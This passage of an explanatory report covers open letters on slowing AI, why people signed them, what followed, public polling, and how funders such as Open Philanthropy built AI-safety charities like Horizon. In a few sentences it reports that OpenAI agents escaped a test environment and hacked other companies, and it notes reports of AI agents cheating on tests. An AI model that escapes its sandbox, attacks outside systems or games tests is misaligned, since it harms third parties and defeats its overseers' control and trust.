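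Signatories have also used this reasoning. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that in February 2026 more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. They accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other, and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

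The theory works less well for companies than for employees. In the example, everyone who is worried would rather speak out once enough others do, so they need only reassurance. Axios described the race between AI laboratories as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by carrying on even if all the others stop. Common knowledge cannot solve that problem, because a company that knows its rivals are worried still gains by overtaking them. If Tegmark was right that many leaders wanted a joint pause, they were closer to the employees' position, but they would still have needed a way to check that the others had stopped. The 2026 signatories asked for tools to make such checks possible.

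### What the pause letter's signatories wanted

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through online forms.

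Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Some signed despite disagreeing with the letter itself. Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. A large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. They talked about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

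They all thought AI was moving too fast, and they hoped a public statement would reach developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to attract regulators because he thought they, rather than a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models behave as expected, would have been content with more public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

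Struckman and Kupiec called their sample "exceptionally small". About a quarter of the people they wrote to replied, and MIT was heavily represented. People who thought their signature needed explaining may have been more willing to talk than those who agreed with the letter, which would exaggerate the amount of dissent. The interviews also took place some weeks after publication, when it was already obvious that no company was pausing, so some people may have remembered their hopes as lower than they were. And the findings cannot be extended to the tens of thousands of members of the public who signed later. But the interviews establish that several well-informed people signed a text they largely rejected, and finding even a few among 37 suggests they were not rare.

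Struckman and Kupiec also put the letter's total at over 50,000 signatures. They did so two years before FLI's statement on superintelligence existed, so the figure cannot come from confusing the two documents. It more likely includes submissions that FLI had not checked.

### Whether such signatures mislead

Vardi and Baeza-Yates signed the call for a pause but did not want one, though readers would naturally assume they did. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, gave Struckman and Kupiec the answer most of the signatories would have given: nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so you weigh it up and sign if "on average the sentiment is aligned" with your own beliefs.

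This is a fair defence of signing, since a person who waited for a perfect text would never sign anything, but it is a weaker defence of how organisers and campaigners use the list afterwards. Under Rosman's rule, a signature shows a general worry about speed. That doesn't justify citing the same names as support for a six-month moratorium, or for the claim that AI might replace humanity. Readers who know the convention will allow for this, but open letters are supposed to influence readers who look at the names and skip the argument, and those readers are the least likely to know the convention.

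Short texts reduce the problem, because it is hard to sign the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023 while rejecting most of it. But the shorter and vaguer a text is, the less readers can tell from a signature what the person wants done. *Pacing the Frontier* partly addressed this by letting signatories publish comments beside their names. Ilya Sutskever, for example, wrote that the idea could backfire if governments carry it out badly. On the first day, however, only 70 of the 1,134 signatories left a public comment.

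### What happened after each letter

| Letter | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | More research on AI safety | Within days, Elon Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research grants |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause | No pause; Senate hearings, a US executive order and an international summit that year |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Make extinction risk a global priority | 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety in November |
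| "Right to warn", June 2024 | Freedom for staff to raise concerns | A 2025 California law strengthened protection for whistleblowers |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition | No prohibition; world leaders at the UN called for restraint in September 2026 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools to pace AI | Company endorsements and executives' calls for a slowdown; opposition to slowing from President Trump |

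The 2015 letter achieved its aim most directly because its organiser could distribute the research money itself, whereas the later demands depended on companies and governments.

One year after the pause letter, FLI's Aguirre acknowledged that the companies had not paused and had if anything sped up, but he pointed to a "flurry of regulatory activity". President Biden had signed an executive order telling developers to share safety test results with the government, the United Kingdom had hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. Tran (2025) was much more critical of this record in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, arguing that governments had produced summits, statements and frameworks but few enforceable actions. By then Trump had rescinded Biden's order, and Tran thought lobbying had turned the European law into a "diluted compromise".

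In 2026 the companies themselves moved much closer to supporting a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that other major developers backed him, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By December Amodei was proposing a legal "speed limit" on the use of AI to build its successors. Anthropic already applied a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026).

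The White House did not follow them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage. His objection did not directly address the July letter, whose signatories had asked for the means to slow down later, but a president who opposes slowing down has little reason to fund those means.

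State politicians were more receptive. On 3 September 2026 five legislators from New York, Illinois and California, all sponsors of AI safety laws, called on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. They argued in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

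### Why the sequence does not show cause

The letters can't be credited with everything in the table's last column, because the letters and the events that followed often had the same causes. FLI dated its pause letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and less than four months after the release of ChatGPT. Those products alarmed researchers into signing, and they also alarmed politicians who may never have read the letter. There were other influences too. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI.

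Some of the policies were already being developed before the letters. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter. The letter may have affected how the final text dealt with models like GPT-4, but negotiators would have had to address that question anyway because of ChatGPT.

The causes of the 2026 events are even harder to separate. On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the employees' letter, the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman told reporters that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Axios traced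 the momentum for a slowdown to these disclosures. OpenAI had also helped to shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, so its endorsement was hardly a result of pressure from the letter, and Anthropic had already taken the position that the letter recorded.

Supporters also credit the same successes to different methods. Aguirre listed the executive order and the AI Act among the developments that followed FLI's public letter. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credited both to the "inside game", the quiet work of safety advocates in governments and regulatory bodies. Both accounts could be partly right, since a public letter may make an official more willing to listen to a quiet adviser. We cannot determine from the order of events how much each contributed.

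A better test would compare lawmakers who had seen a letter with similar lawmakers who had not, but nobody seems to have tried this. The next best evidence is a detail that would be hard to explain without the letter. The state legislators' statement contains one, the phrase "pace the frontier", which was unusual before July 2026 and which five politicians were using five weeks later. They seem to have taken the phrase from the letter, but their alarm seems to have come from the news, since the reasons they gave were reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies.

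The 2023 letter probably changed what respectable people were willing to say. Two months after FLI published it, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about human extinction, which would have been a strange thing for a chief executive to do a year earlier. But ChatGPT had already done much to shift opinion, so Tegmark's claim that the letter turned a taboo into a mainstream view is too strong. The case that the letter affected legislation is much weaker.

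### What the public thinks of the demands

Tegmark also told Albergotti that opinion polls had changed after the letter, and that two-thirds of Americans now wanted some kind of pause. Polls show broad support for slowing AI down, but they are much weaker evidence that the letter changed anyone's mind.

Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 American adults online on 14 April 2023, about two weeks after the pause letter became news. Its report, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), found that 51% supported a temporary pause on some kinds of AI development, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral. YouGov had asked similar questions shortly before and found 58% to 61% in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities suspected that its figure was lower because its wording was more neutral.

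The choice of pollster also matters. AI Impacts' comparison of such surveys includes one that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute, in which 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. AI Impacts cautioned that the institute campaigns for a more careful approach to AI, and that Rethink Priorities might have an agenda too. The institute's and Rethink Priorities' results are similar, however, with supporters outnumbering opponents by about two to one in both.

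In June 2023, within days of the one-sentence extinction statement's publication, Rethink Priorities also polled Americans about it and reported that most agreed. Respondents read the statement as part of the poll, so the results measured their reaction to the idea, not how many people the statement had reached.

In a newer survey, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, Ortutay and Sanders reported. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that eight in ten wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control, which were the main priorities. Slightly fewer than half thought it was highly important to compete with China, the concern behind Trump's opposition to a slowdown. Most people, 67%, disapproved of his handling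 of AI.

The public seems closer to the 2026 letter than to the more drastic ones. In CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That is compatible with FLI's own survey, in which a majority supported prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. A ban on one future kind of AI would let most development continue, and "until proven safe" is an easy condition to accept.

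The difference between the 51% of 2023 and the 64% of 2026 doesn't measure a change in opinion, because a person can think that AI is moving too fast and still oppose a pause. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the same question in 2023 and again two years later, and the share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%. That looks like a real change in opinion, but millions of Britons also began to use chatbots in those two years, and the survey can't separate the effect of that experience from the effect of anything FLI or the Center for AI Safety published.

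### Supporters who doubt the method

Some of the sharpest criticism of the letters comes from people who share the organisers' fears. Soares thought *Pacing the Frontier* was progress but far from candid. He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and the engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. *The Open Letter*, a commentary from CASMI, a machine-safety centre at Northwestern University, made a similar complaint about the "right to warn" letter of 2024, calling it "baffling" that former OpenAI employees had written about non-disclosure agreements instead of the dangers they had seen. This was a little unfair, since the agreements were one reason employees could not describe those dangers. But the criticism does show that organisers say less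 about the dangers when they choose a demand that is easy to defend.

Another reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, and do little when they are aimed at a government. Two earlier cases offer some support for this. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and he was back within days. In July 1945 some 70 scientists on the Manhattan Project petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb before giving Japan a chance to surrender. The bomb had already been built, so they could not prevent its use by leaving, and the petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* have leverage somewhere in between. They addressed a government that does not depend on them, but their employers do, though their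 work will become easier to replace if AI research is automated as they expect.

Other supporters want a mass movement. The research group Social Change Lab concluded that most AI safety advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". PauseAI's American branch wants to turn the public's existing support for a pause into action. Michael Trazzi, an activist who had found a one-day PauseAI protest too easy to ignore, went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Supporters of an open letter only have to sign it, but Trazzi thought companies respond to people who keep coming back and are "actually being annoying".

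Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that its demonstrations are often very small because people who understand the issue tend not to like protesting. The writer Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement at all, because he expects simplistic slogans to take it over and serious organisations to suffer by association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that violence can bring down a whole movement, but that unpopular protests can also help moderate groups. The British group Insulate Britain's road blockades were very unpopular, but they drew so much attention to home insulation that more moderate groups made headway.

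People who share Leicht's doubts would instead place knowledgeable advocates in laboratories, think tanks and government offices. Transformer credited that approach with concrete results, including the British government's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from the leading companies to evaluate their models. But its gains have also been easy to reverse. Trump cancelled the American executive order with one of his own, and few voters had reason to object because they had never heard of the reporting scheme that was lost.

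The political theorist Hélène Landemore rejects the choice between campaigning in public and persuading officials in private. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she argued that slogans would not slow AI development, and proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI laboratories and national governments. Such an assembly would be more representative than the signatories of an open letter, since organisers choose whom to invite and signatories decide for themselves whether to sign. It would still need some government or company to follow its decisions.

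## How funders create new charities, and why

A few people can write an open letter in a few weeks, but briefing officials year after year, or training people to do it, takes an organisation with paid staff. In the early 2010s hardly any organisation worked on the dangers of advanced AI, so the field's funders paid to start new ones. The funders' critics find this more suspicious than the letters, because several groups that one donor started can look independent of one another.

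Foundations were helping to create charities long before anyone campaigned about AI. In 1981 the Field Foundation of New York provided seed money for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which became one of Washington's most influential think tanks on poverty. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which commissioned a history of the centre, told a reader that the Field Foundation had spent down its money and closed in the late 1980s. The centre carried on, so a founding grant need not leave a charity permanently dependent on its original funder.

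### From a gap to an organisation

A new charity usually begins when a funder, or somebody the funder trusts, notices useful work that nobody is doing. The funder then needs a person to do it, and choosing one is risky in a young field. Campos and Schiff point out that AI safety had no specialised degrees, established university programmes or past successes by which to judge applicants, so funders had to back people without the usual credentials. Campos, who started SaferAI, is one of those people.

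Until a new project has its own legal entity and tax exemption, someone else has to employ its staff and sign its contracts. This may be the funder, a university or an existing charity. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, began inside Rethink Priorities, the research group that polled Americans about the pause letter. Once a project looks viable, its leaders incorporate it, appoint a board and receive a founding grant.

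Later grants keep a new charity running. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum for its policy work, and lists another of $828,049 to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for salaries and other running costs. These renewals probably give a funder more influence than the founding grant does. The charity already has the founding money, but a director with salaries to pay has to consider what the funder will think of next year's plans.

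### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

Horizon, a Washington charity that places technical experts in government offices and think tanks, went through all of these stages. The press has investigated it more than any other charity of its kind.

Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, noticed the gap in 2019 while hiring staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University. He kept meeting people who knew a great deal about AI but had no experience of policy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that hiring them was risky, and that teaching policy people the basics of AI was often easier. He tried to advise the technical people instead of hiring them, but knew of very few programmes to send them to.

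Zwetsloot already knew Open Philanthropy, because it was CSET's main funder. He had never run a non-profit and had no legal entity to receive a grant, so Open Philanthropy agreed to host a fellowship on a trial basis while he ran it. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications on the Effective Altruism Forum, with the stated aim of enlarging the community of people who worked on both US policy and its "longtermism-motivated work". Longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future is one of the main moral priorities today.

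Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the cost of the first cohort at $2,869,940. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna pay most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended through Good Ventures, their foundation. The money went to the fellows, some of their hosts and the programme's running costs, and came to about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows. Five worked in government, including one in a senator's office and one in the Pentagon's policy office. The other ten went to think tanks and similar non-profits, including CSET.

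#### The founding grant

Horizon became a separate charity in 2022. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reproduces Horizon's tax filings, and Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists the charity's funders, using the filings of the foundations that paid it.

| Year | Income | Spending | Traceable sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $222,005 | Good Ventures, $11,837,990; Open Philanthropy Action Fund, $100,000 |
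| 2023 | $4,351,283 | $4,214,849 | About $140,000 in small grants |
| 2024 | $13,091,933 | $5,243,974 | $11.2 million through three hosts of donor-advised funds |

Grantable dates the Good Ventures gift to 2023, but Horizon's tax return places it in 2022. The public copy omits donors' names, but its figures are enough to identify the gift. American charities must report how much of their support comes from the public, and each large donor counts towards that figure only up to 2% of total support. For Horizon in 2022, that limit was $238,760, and the return reports public support of $338,760, which is $100,000 more. One donor must therefore have given $11,837,990 and all the others a combined $100,000, which matches the two grants to the dollar.

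Grantable also lists $6.45 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. That sum does not fit the accounts for any of the three years and is probably a duplicate or an error, so it is better left out of any total.

All of Horizon's first-year income thus came from Open Philanthropy's circle, and 99% of it came from a single foundation. But the gift was large enough to give Horizon some freedom, since it would have covered nearly three years of spending at the 2023 rate. A funder who wanted to keep a new charity obedient would have done better to give it a few months' funding at a time.

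Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he had always planned for Open Philanthropy to be one funder among several. The filings don't show whether that has happened. About 86% of Horizon's 2024 income came through National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy, which host donor-advised funds, so the original donors are unknown. Horizon may have found many new donors or only one or two. Foundations that gave under their own names gave much less. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, for example, gave $75,000.

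Horizon's first board had three voting members. Two were its paid directors, Zwetsloot and Joan Gass. The third was Helen Toner, who worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. Horizon's tax return lists one of the three as independent, presumably Toner. "Independent" here roughly means that a board member takes no pay from the charity and has no significant business with it, so a former employee of the main funder can qualify.

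#### How fellows get their places

Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* describes how people applied for the second cohort, just before Horizon took over. Applicants sent a CV, short answers about their motives and an essay, and those applying to think tanks also sent a writing sample. Most needed several years' experience and expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related field, though recent graduates could apply for junior posts at think tanks. Applicants did not need policy experience.

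Those chosen for agencies and think tanks trained part-time for ten weeks, in the evenings and over two weekends. They learned how the institutions work and how to write for officials. They then had two months to persuade an office to take them. Programme staff made introductions and coached them for interviews, but the office decided whether to accept them. Anyone who found no host had to leave. Candidates for Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks with a partner organisation. Placements normally lasted a year and could be extended for a second.

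The programme paid $105,000 a year to experienced fellows and $70,000 to junior ones, plus help with health insurance. Grantable lists $113,000 and $75,000 for the 2026 cohort. The pay is good for a congressional office, but Zwetsloot said he kept it well below private-sector levels to avoid attracting people who would never work for a government salary afterwards.

Horizon selects the pool of candidates, and hosts choose fellows from it and set their work. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions, does not tell its fellows what positions to take, and turns away donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. One early fellow helped run a federal programme that gave out free Covid tests and masks, work that seems unrelated to AI lobbying.

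But a programme can shape policy through whom it selects, without telling fellows what to think. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session for the first applicants, the organisers wrote that they were "particularly excited to support" people who shared Open Philanthropy's concern with how a few technologies would affect the distant future. A fellow chosen partly for caring about catastrophic risk does not need to be told to raise it at work. That preference dates from Open Philanthropy's trial, and Horizon may have dropped it, but Horizon's claim that it does not impart opinions does not address the concern about selection.

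Horizon's early results look good. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, counted more than 50 placements and found that everyone who had finished a fellowship had stayed in policy or public service, but concluded that it was too early to judge the effect on their careers. Horizon picks people who already want to work in policy, so many of them might have got there anyway. Campos and Schiff describe comparing what a grant produced with what would have happened without it as central to how the field's funders think, but nobody seems to have made that comparison for Horizon.

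### Outsiders on loan to the government

US federal law normally forbids private organisations to pay officials for doing their government jobs, so a charity that wants to pay someone working in an agency needs an exception. The usual one is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024) calls a "talent exchange". Congress meant the act to let federal, state and local governments lend each other staff, but universities and some non-profits can lend staff too.

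A non-profit qualifies if one of its main functions is to provide governments or universities with advice, research, education or similar services related to public management. The person on loan must normally have worked for the non-profit for at least 90 days. The agency and the lender sign an agreement on duties and pay, and the agency may refund all, part or none of the salary. The loan can last two years and be extended by up to two more. During the loan, the person can do the same work as a civil servant. The National Science Foundation has for decades relied on academics on loan to help run its grant programmes.

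The Stanford legal scholars Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) call this "governing by assignment". They see it as an important response to the federal government's severe staff shortage, especially in science and technology, and note that legal scholarship had overlooked it.

The Federation of American Scientists, a much older charity, uses the Act for its own fellowships. The federation says that more than 20 philanthropic donors pay into a pool, and that most of its fellows are contractors whom it places in agencies through arrangements such as the 1970 Act. Horizon appears to partner with the federation. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $544,000 in grants from Horizon to the federation, 44% of Horizon's grants. The most likely explanation is that the federation placed some of Horizon's fellows, in which case the Act probably covered them.

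The Act does not apply to Congress, which has its own ethics rules for visiting fellows. Horizon's next largest grants went to two organisations with experience there, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to congressional offices since 1973. Charities were therefore paying people who help to write laws before Horizon did, and members of Congress have accepted such help for half a century, mostly without controversy.

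The rules have a weakness relevant to this dispute. A person on loan to an agency must keep out of decisions that would affect their employer's finances, but not those that would affect the finances of their employer's donors. A charity whose main donor owned shares in an AI company could therefore lend somebody to work on AI policy, whereas Google could not lend an engineer to work on a decision about Google. The host office would know who had sent the fellow, but not necessarily who had funded the placement.

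### Founders and funders in Cambridge and Georgetown

Tallinn has often been both a founder and a donor. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. Tallinn said he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price introduced him to the astronomer Martin Rees, and in 2012 the three men founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Tallinn provided seed money. The university provided a legal home, which made a long incubation unnecessary, and an academic reputation that a donor could not have given a new charity.

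The work that Tallinn's gift helped to start later attracted money from outside the AI safety world. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, an old British research foundation with no special interest in human extinction, awarded £10 million for a sister centre at Cambridge on the future of intelligence, with Price as its first director.

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which started small and relied heavily on volunteers until Elon Musk's gift in 2015. He helped to create FLI and continued to help govern it, whereas Open Philanthropy funded Horizon, which other people ran.

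CSET was much larger from the start. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made a founding grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown, where Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, was to run the new centre. It added tens of millions of dollars in 2021. Few think tanks have opened with so much money, and one funder supplied nearly all of it. Yet much of CSET's early research dealt with computer chips, Chinese AI and the immigration of skilled workers, subjects that interested officials who had never thought about human extinction. Either Open Philanthropy let the researchers choose their subjects, or it judged that expertise on those subjects would help with the dangers it cared about, or both.

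### FLI's windfall and the Future of Life Foundation

FLI's endowment came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The anonymous creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu had sent him about half of all its coins, unasked, as a publicity stunt. When the price soared in May 2021, he destroyed most of his coins and gave the rest away, some to Covid relief in India and some to FLI. FLI recorded $665.8 million in income that year, more than sixty times what Musk had given for its first research grants.

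After Buterin's donation, FLI no longer needed donors and could fund other groups itself. FLI is a poor example of a charity created to carry out a funder's plan, because it was already seven years old and had published two of its best-known texts when the money arrived, and Buterin has no role in its decisions. Because FLI already has the money, no donor can withhold it if FLI publishes something unpopular. This makes FLI independent, but it also means that FLI answers to hardly anyone outside its own leadership.

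FLI has since started organisations of its own. In 2024 Anna Yelizarova developed a project there on how governments could respond to the economic effects of AI, and it became a separate body, the Windfall Trust. FLI's leaders have also set up the Future of Life Foundation to start other organisations. One of the first was the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research group.

An incubator of this kind can choose an idea before it recruits anyone to carry it out. Horizon instead began with a problem Zwetsloot had come across in his own job. Founders who take on an incubator's idea, and also depend on the incubator for money and contacts, have less bargaining power. Critics would learn more by asking who chose a charity's mission than who first funded it.

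### Were the institutions missing?

Funders most often say they created new charities because the field was new and nobody else was doing the work. This was clearly true in the early years. When Tallinn met Price, only a few small groups studied the risk that AI might escape human control, and companies and governments had almost no staff working on it.

The argument is weaker for Horizon. The AAAS and TechCongress already placed technical experts in Washington, and Open Philanthropy told applicants that its target offices in Congress and the executive branch were "very similar" to theirs. The main differences it gave were that its fellows could also go to think tanks and that it preferred people who shared its concern with the long term. But the older programmes supplied few people, if any, with these particular worries and skills.

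That was still a reasonable gap to fill. Governments need more people who understand AI, as Ho and colleagues found, and nobody expects an environmental foundation to train experts who are indifferent to the environment. Horizon's supporters usually say that government lacks technical expertise, which almost any official would accept. Open Philanthropy made that claim too in its early announcements, but it also said that government lacked people who shared the funder's priorities, which is a political judgement.

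Relying on so few donors to fill the gap was also risky. Campos and Schiff argue that a movement run by an elite, without many small donors or a large membership, depends on its patrons and is exposed to the risks they bring. Their example is Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. His foundation had become one of the field's largest funders within a year. After the collapse, its staff resigned, grants it had promised never arrived, and some charities had to consider returning money they had already spent.

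### Independence from AI companies

Funders also argue that the public needs experts who do not work for AI companies. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that society could not "rely exclusively on companies to govern important technologies". Charities such as Horizon can meet this need only if their funding is independent of the industry, and much of the field's funding has links to it.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat. Campos and Schiff describe the dispute over that grant. Its critics think it helped OpenAI speed up a dangerous race. Its defenders reply that OpenAI would soon have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave safety advocates a say in what the company did. On either view, Open Philanthropy was trying to influence OpenAI from the inside.

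The links may soon strengthen. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving is funding Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concluded that outside scrutiny of the companies was coming to depend on their market value.

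How far this compromises a charity depends on what the donor still owns. If a charity's report damages the company, a donor who still holds shares loses money, unlike one who has sold them. A charity that expects a large gift after the shares are listed might lose too. Campos and Schiff think that friendships and financial ties with AI companies may discourage funders from supporting work the companies would find too hostile. PauseAI's shortage of money is consistent with this, though a funder could also turn it down because they doubt that protests work.

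Horizon has drawn the same objection because some of its fellows came straight from large AI companies. Zwetsloot replied that former employees are often among the companies' critics. The "right to warn" letter, which staff wrote in 2024, is a good example, but a few outspoken people reveal little about how the rest would treat a former employer.

### Political arms

Funders also help charities add a 501(c)(4) for lobbying, as the Center for AI Safety did with its Action Fund. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on lobbying by charities and pointed out that a group could keep a charity for its other work and lobby through a separate affiliate. The two must keep separate accounts so that tax-deductible gifts do not pay for unlimited lobbying, but they can share a name, an office, staff and most of a board if each pays its share of the costs.

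In 2025 Tallinn's fund recommended more than twice as much money for the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund as for the charity itself. The Sierra Club, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Heritage Foundation also pair a charity with a separate advocacy group, so this structure is not a sign of bad faith.

Funders who call this a legal separation are right about the money, but that doesn't mean the two organisations make their decisions separately. The usual reason for having both is to pursue one set of aims by two legal routes. Money can also move from the political side to the charitable one. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, for example, gave Horizon $100,000 in its first year. Horizon reported no lobbying or campaign activity that year, and it had to stay within the limits on charities regardless of who funded its work.

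## The charge that safety warnings serve AI companies

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have both put money into Anthropic as well as into charities that warn about AI, so it is natural to wonder whether the warnings are good for business. Some critics in the technology industry are sure of it. Their argument has three premises:

- Strict safety rules cost small firms more, relative to their size, than large ones.
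- The large AI companies know this and want such rules.
- Open letters and safety charities help the companies to get them.

If all of this is true, people who sign letters about extinction are helping OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shut out competitors, whether or not they mean to. That would not show that the danger is invented, because a company can profit from an accurate warning.

### Baptists and bootleggers

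The best-known version of the argument comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published a week after CAIS's one-sentence statement on extinction, he applied an old idea of the economist Bruce Yandle to AI.

In the 1970s Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government. He expected businesses to oppose the expensive ones, but some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of them. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained that firms want protection from competition, and that a carefully designed rule can provide it while the public believes the rule is there for the public's good. His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which Baptists campaign for because they think drinking is wrong and bootleggers like because it removes their competition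 for the day.

Andreessen used Prohibition as the example instead. In his account, the Baptists of AI sincerely believe that it may destroy humanity, while the bootleggers are "CEOs who stand to make more money if regulatory barriers are erected". He thought the bootleggers usually win and use the Baptists as cover. A month later he said on a podcast that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" in which nobody could work on AI without "fleets of lawyers". He said they hoped to keep out open-source developers as well as startups. An a16z spokesperson would not say which companies he meant (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate*).

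Andreessen also suspected that anyone paid to worry about AI was a bootlegger. This stretches the idea too far, because a researcher at a safety charity has a financial interest in people staying worried but gains nothing if a few companies divide up the market. If a stake in the outcome is enough to discredit someone, it also discredits Andreessen, whose firm, a16z, invests in startups and who sat on the board of Meta when it was releasing its models for others to use and modify. The firm's *The Precautionary Empire* later repeated the charge against advocacy groups, and it presents a16z's political programme as a defence of new companies against established ones.

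The bootlegger in Yandle's example gains from the Sunday law because he ignores it while the bar has to close. A law that applies only to the most advanced AI models would put the largest companies, such as OpenAI, in the bar's position, because they would have to obey it and most startups wouldn't. The analogy fits much better if every developer needs a licence, because OpenAI can pay for the paperwork and a company of ten people may not be able to. Whether safety rules favour large companies therefore depends partly on whom they cover.

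### Sacks against Anthropic

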